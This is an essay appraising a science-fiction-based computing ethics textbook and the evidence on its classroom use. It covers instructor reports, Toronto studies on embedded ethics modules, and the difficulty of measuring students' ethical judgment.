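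Tsang's choice is weak evidence against the chapter, because some drafts of the relevant chapters were not yet available when the course began in 2020. Contextual integrity fits well with Burton's view. It explains what went wrong when news from Aaron's school reached his home, and it gives a designer something to check.

### Can a framework go into a machine?

In the Divinity School interview, Swiatek made the stronger claim that, because each framework has a history and internal tensions, the frameworks "cannot possibly yield answers to specific moral conundrums" and nobody can program them into a machine. Burton did not comment on this claim in the interview.

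Burton's earlier work with Goldsmith gives some support for this. In their case about the open letter on AI weapons, two deontologists could reach opposite answers from different principles. An engineer told to build a deontological robot would have to choose between those principles, because deontology as a whole doesn't determine which one to use. The robot would then have to recognise what is in front of it, for instance whether a soldier is surrendering, which no moral theory can determine.

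A critic could reply that traditions full of tension regularly give answers. Judges decide cases under laws with long histories and many contradictions. A computer can rank options using a particular version of utilitarianism, given a fixed measure of welfare and a forecast of what each option will do, though the answer may be a bad one. This objection leaves Swiatek with a weaker claim, that a framework gives no single answer until somebody chooses a version of it and describes the situation. That is still a useful warning to programmers who hope to hand their responsibility over to a theory.

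The critic could also say that engineers no longer have to write ethics down as rules. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, including many moral arguments, and developers then adjust their behaviour with examples and written principles. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) uses science fiction to try to improve the behaviour of robots, and its list of more than 700 sources includes a 1909 work by Forster. Swiatek could answer that this training does not program a framework into anything, and that people still select the examples. That answer defends the wording of the claim but leaves open whether such a machine could judge well.

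### What other people have made of the book

Most published comments on the book come from people connected with it. Burton told the Divinity School that its introduction to the three classical theories was the best they had ever seen. Tsang, who did not write the book, also found these chapters particularly useful, because computing students could follow them and see why they mattered. Tsang thought pairing chapters with stories helped demonstrate the concepts.

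Matthew Spradling of the University of Michigan-Flint praised the authors' insight into the deeper meaning of each chapter, but wanted a notice before each story listing any graphic content. Some scenes could distress students who had lived through abuse or confinement, and a student reading at home might read them without support. Spradling skipped scenes in class where necessary but didn't want the authors to remove such material, since a story about sexual assault makes no sense without it. A list of warnings would be easy to add, although it would give away some of what readers are supposed to discover for themselves.

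Nanette Veilleux, who used the book in a first-year writing course at Simmons University in Boston, valued the frameworks and the stories most. Fiction gave students the distance from their own opinions that the trio had hoped for, but the stories got mixed reviews, and Veilleux added longer works such as the novel *Klara and the Sun*. All three instructors published these opinions jointly with Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei, so they are not independent reviewers, though their criticisms are specific enough to be useful. Outside this group, Cecilia Aragon highlighted the book in the opening keynote of SIGCSE 2025, a large conference on computing education, according to Burton and colleagues.

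A copy of the book's Goodreads page shows only nine ratings, of which seven are four or five stars, one is two stars and one is one star. A co-author, who admits to possible bias, wrote the only review. The other comment is from someone who wanted to read the book and hoped for a free edition because the printed one costs $85. That price could be an obstacle for students at UIC, a large percentage of whom receive significant federal aid.

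## What classroom reports show

Shortly after the textbook came out, its authors told AIhub that students' responses had been "overwhelmingly positive". But in the experience report that Burton and colleagues published in February 2026, six instructors each describe a course they taught from the book, and four of them mention a problem with the book or with how students responded to it.

### Burton's course at UIC

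UIC requires the course of all its computer science and data science undergraduates, and nobody else can take it. Most are in their third or fourth year, and the university caps each section at 30. Many are the first in their family to attend college, and many are not native speakers of English. (The account is in the first person and unsigned, but Burton is the only author from UIC.)

Burton calls small-group discussion the course's "lab". The groups usually discuss a story from the textbook, and every assignment involves reading and interpreting one. Burton pairs each ethical framework with a story, which students describe and analyse using that framework's concepts. In the last month of the course, after several preparatory assignments, each student takes a turn leading their group's discussion of a story.

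Burton spends one day each on "Technology and Society" and "Personhood and Privacy", the chapter Burton had called the most exciting in the book, and chooses different passages from them depending on the news and students' interests. Burton found that most of the students were unprepared for conceptually difficult reading, so Burton assigns 8–12 well-chosen pages for each meeting and introduces other ideas from the chapter in class. At that rate, reading the full 74-page chapter on ethical frameworks would take at least seven meetings. Students at UIC probably learn much of the book's content from Burton's explanations.

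A few students still complained that the course was "too much like an English class", and some found the textbook and the stories too hard to read. Burton accepted that both suit universities less well when many students are international or poorly prepared for reading. This concession is significant because Goldsmith and Mattei first taught with science fiction to make unfamiliar material less threatening. Shorter assignments reduce the amount of reading but not its difficulty, and an instructor can't cut a short story as easily as a chapter.

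Most students nevertheless reported enjoying the course and its focus on fiction. About 75% described a heightened sense of empathy or compassion in their final reflections or course evaluations. One student wrote about imagining themselves as the main character and then doing the same with people in their own life. Another credited classmates, who had noticed things in the stories that the student would have missed.

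The 75% figure is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Burton doesn't give the number of students behind it or the question they answered. If the question mentioned empathy, many students would have agreed out of politeness, but it would be impressive if three-quarters had raised it unprompted. They were also writing at the end of a course whose instructor hoped to make them more compassionate, and nobody had measured their empathy at the start. Even a real increase in empathy would not show that students had become better at noticing ethical problems in software, which is closer to the course's purpose.

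### The other five courses

The other instructors used the book in quite different settings:

| University | Course | Students | Use of the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Elective in computer ethics, open to all majors | 115 | Basis of the syllabus |
| Tulane | Elective on technology and society, mostly taken by non-scientists | 150 | Two weeks |
| Michigan-Flint | Required computer ethics course, taught over Zoom | 35 | Throughout |
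| Carleton | Elective for upper-year computing students | 60 or more | Ethical theories and stories, with added technical topics |
| Simmons | First-year writing course for future engineers | 15–20 | Chapters 1–6, with longer works |

Kentucky's course grew from 45 students to 115, but the department had started an undergraduate certificate in AI that requires an ethics class, so the growth is weak evidence of science fiction's appeal. The university library bought a licence that let students read the textbook free, but many read only the stories, which they needed for assignments. One student wrote that they hadn't understood many of the readings or how these related to computer science.

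At Michigan-Flint, Matthew Spradling's class reads a story together in one of its two weekly meetings. This takes half the class time, but it ensures that every student knows the story and lets Spradling skip the distressing scenes that he thought the book should warn readers about. Students have to restate a partner's position and check that they have understood it before they argue with it.

The report's two numerical ratings are high. Students at Tulane gave the course materials and worksheets 4.6 out of 5 for helping them learn, and 35 of the 98 who completed evaluations praised the readings and worksheets in optional comments. Carleton's evaluations averaged 4.73 out of 5. Neither rating is for the book alone, because Tulane's course also used *The Innovators*, Walter Isaacson's history of computing, and Alan Tsang had added a good deal of other material to the Carleton course. Both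 courses were electives, so the students had chosen to take them.

At Simmons, Nanette Veilleux gave each team one framework to apply to every text all semester, then mixed the teams so that each student had to speak for a framework in discussion. Students said this deepened their understanding of ethical issues, but they also wanted a system that would settle right and wrong, and were frustrated to be left with competing benefits and harms. Simmons has a strong social justice mission, and some students were also annoyed when a story seemed contrived to produce a grey area.

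The first part of that complaint resembles the one a student in the early Kentucky course made about dilemmas without answers. The second part is a better objection. A writer can arrange a plot so that the considerations on each side balance, and a student who reads twelve such plots may conclude that moral questions usually balance too. But some have a clear answer, such as whether an employer who steals wages is doing wrong, and careful description only makes it clearer. The obvious remedy is to include a few cases in which the same patient work leads students to a definite answer.

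### Is it the stories or the discussion?

Students praised discussion at least as warmly as the fiction. Many of Burton's students said interpreting the stories with other people mattered most, and most of Goldsmith's said they enjoyed talking in small groups. One Tulane student called class discussions and worksheets the strongest parts of the course. At Simmons, almost all students appreciated the student-led discussions, while opinions of the short stories were mixed.

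Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei argued in 2018 that stories prepare students better than case studies. None of the six instructors taught a comparison group, so the report can't separate the effect of fiction from that of small-group discussion with a well-prepared teacher. A class that discussed case studies in the same way might have written similar evaluations. UIC would be a good place to test this because it teaches a required course in small sections, and some could use case studies while others used stories.

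The instructors were also describing their own courses, and three of them had written the book. They had reason to remember what went well, so their complaints are more credible than their praise. The report is good evidence that instructors can teach from the book in very different universities and that reading is the most common obstacle, but weak evidence that students reason better afterwards.

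### Studies with a comparison group

Researchers at the University of Toronto have tested a different way of teaching ethics, in which instructors add short modules to ordinary computing courses. In 2022 Diane Horton and colleagues published a study of two modules on COVID-19 contact tracing, which sets privacy against public health. Students argued for the position of an assigned party, such as health professionals. At the start and end of the study they answered six questions, scored out of a total of 42, about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them.

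Somerset reports in *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’* that the average among the 217 students who took the modules rose from 28.1 to 32.4. Among 624 students in a different programming course without the modules, it rose from 27.9 to 28.2. The final gap between the groups is about six-tenths of a standard deviation, which is a fairly large effect for two classes.

Unlike the 2026 report, this study had a comparison group, so it's unlikely that an ordinary semester of computing would have produced the same rise. But the researchers didn't assign students to the groups at random, and the groups differed. For example, 38% of the comparison group were women, against 24% of those who took the modules. The students also rated their own interest and confidence, which can rise while reasoning stays the same. Burton and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they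 cite the study as showing that modules are effective in raising "ethical reasoning".

Confidence may still matter. Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, surveyed computing students and professionals in the United States. Among those who had noticed an ethical problem at work, those more confident in their ability to deal with such problems were somewhat more likely to have acted. Their confidence may have led them to act, or it may have come from having acted.

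In the same survey, respondents who had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism were more confident than those who hadn't, and had more faith that workplaces would respond to concerns. But they were also more inclined towards techno-solutionism, the belief that technology alone can solve social problems. The survey measured this belief with four statements, one of which was that computing can solve any problem given enough resources.

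Padiyath and colleagues asked only whether people had taken a course, not what it was like, so the result may not apply to Burton's. People who already believed in technology may also have been more likely to take a course. Burton's emphasis on messy problems seems like a sensible way to counter optimism of this sort, but an instructor who measured only confidence could mistake that optimism for success.

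### After the course

Burton wants the course to have a lasting effect, and a second Toronto study, from 2023, offers evidence on how long the effects of ethics teaching last. According to the summary in Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues' *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), students' scores fell between semesters and returned to their earlier level after another module. Taking several modules in the same semester brought no further gain. In the abstract, printed in the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*, the Toronto team concluded that a modest number of modules spread over a degree may be enough.

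If scores can fall that quickly, students at UIC may be writing their final reflections when they are most enthusiastic. A full semester of discussion could well have a more lasting effect than a module, but an instructor would have to contact former students to find out. The Toronto results also suggest adding reminders of ethics to later technical courses. Burton, who contributed to a 2022 SIGCSE item called *Moving Toward a Responsible CS Curriculum: Every Course Has a Role to Play*, seems to have been sympathetic to this idea.

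The Toronto team has also followed students into work placements and compares them with students who did not take the modules, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*. In *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?*, Horton, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked whether the modules led students to learn more about ethics on their own and helped them recognise and handle ethical problems at work. Their results suggested that modules can have this kind of benefit, though the researchers wanted further assessment. Burton chaired the SIGCSE session where they presented the paper.

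Graduates who recognise a problem may still not act differently. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about looking for a job. Respondents ranked six factors by how much they mattered. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. Some respondents had applied to a company connected with a practice that concerned them. When shown examples of the company's conduct, only 55% of this group said they were less likely to apply there.

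Nearly all the respondents' universities taught some ethics. The survey had no comparison group that wasn't taught ethics, so it can't show that the teaching failed. Respondents might have cared even less without it. Many also had practical reasons. One said they would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Burton's students, many of whom depend on federal aid, could be in a similar position. A course that helps them see what is wrong with an employer won't make the salary easier to turn down, but it might help them raise a concern once they work there.

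Students may also make ethical decisions without using the frameworks. Abdalla and colleagues describe an earlier study in which students in a computing ethics course decided what to do in hypothetical cases, such as whether to meet a deadline by delivering software that might have bugs. Few of them referred to the ethical theories they had encountered. Burton's students practise applying a theory to a story, but an assignment that names the theory can't show whether they would think of it unprompted.

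### Measuring judgment, and the teacher's authority

Burton had worked on assessment well before the 2026 report, in *Assessment of CS Students' Ethical Reasoning Skills* and *Assessing Ethical Thinking about AI*, both from 2020, and *Learning Outcomes and Assessments for Ethical Computing*, from SIGCSE 2022. Burton's aims are hard to write as learning outcomes, which state what students should be able to do after a course, because it is hard to grade tolerating discomfort. It would be easier to give students an unfamiliar scenario at the start and end of the course and compare how many of the affected people they identify. None of the six accounts in the 2026 report includes such a test.

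Burton discussed a related difficulty, the teacher's role, on a SIGCSE panel in March 2024. The other panelists were Kristel Clayville, Burton's co-author on the medical ethics paper, and three computing educators from other universities. *Managing Authority When Teaching Computing Ethics* (Burton, Clayville and colleagues, 2024) addressed computer scientists who are wary of teaching ethics because they lack training. The panel argued that an ethics course is mainly about developing students' capacity for reflection and inquiry, so the teacher doesn't need to be an authority who transmits knowledge.

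This is reassuring for a nervous instructor, but a teacher still has to know the frameworks well enough to correct a student who misuses one. According to the panel's description, most of the work is persuading students that they can and should keep caring about the effects of what they build. A teacher who does this is taking a side on at least one moral question, which is reasonable. The persuasion also affects the evidence, because after a semester of it students know what a good final reflection is supposed to contain.

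Generative AI makes written reflections even harder to rely on. A student can now ask a chatbot to summarise ten pages, analyse a story as a deontologist would, and describe a newfound compassion for its characters. The 2026 report discusses generative AI only as something for students to study. Tsang lists it among the technologies in the Carleton course, and Spradling's students finish by drafting ethical rules for a new technology, with image generation as one possible subject. Burton's account of UIC doesn't mention generative AI. The UIC course has some protection against chatbot-written work in its last month, because a student leading a live discussion has to respond to whatever the others say, and a prepared summary is of limited help.
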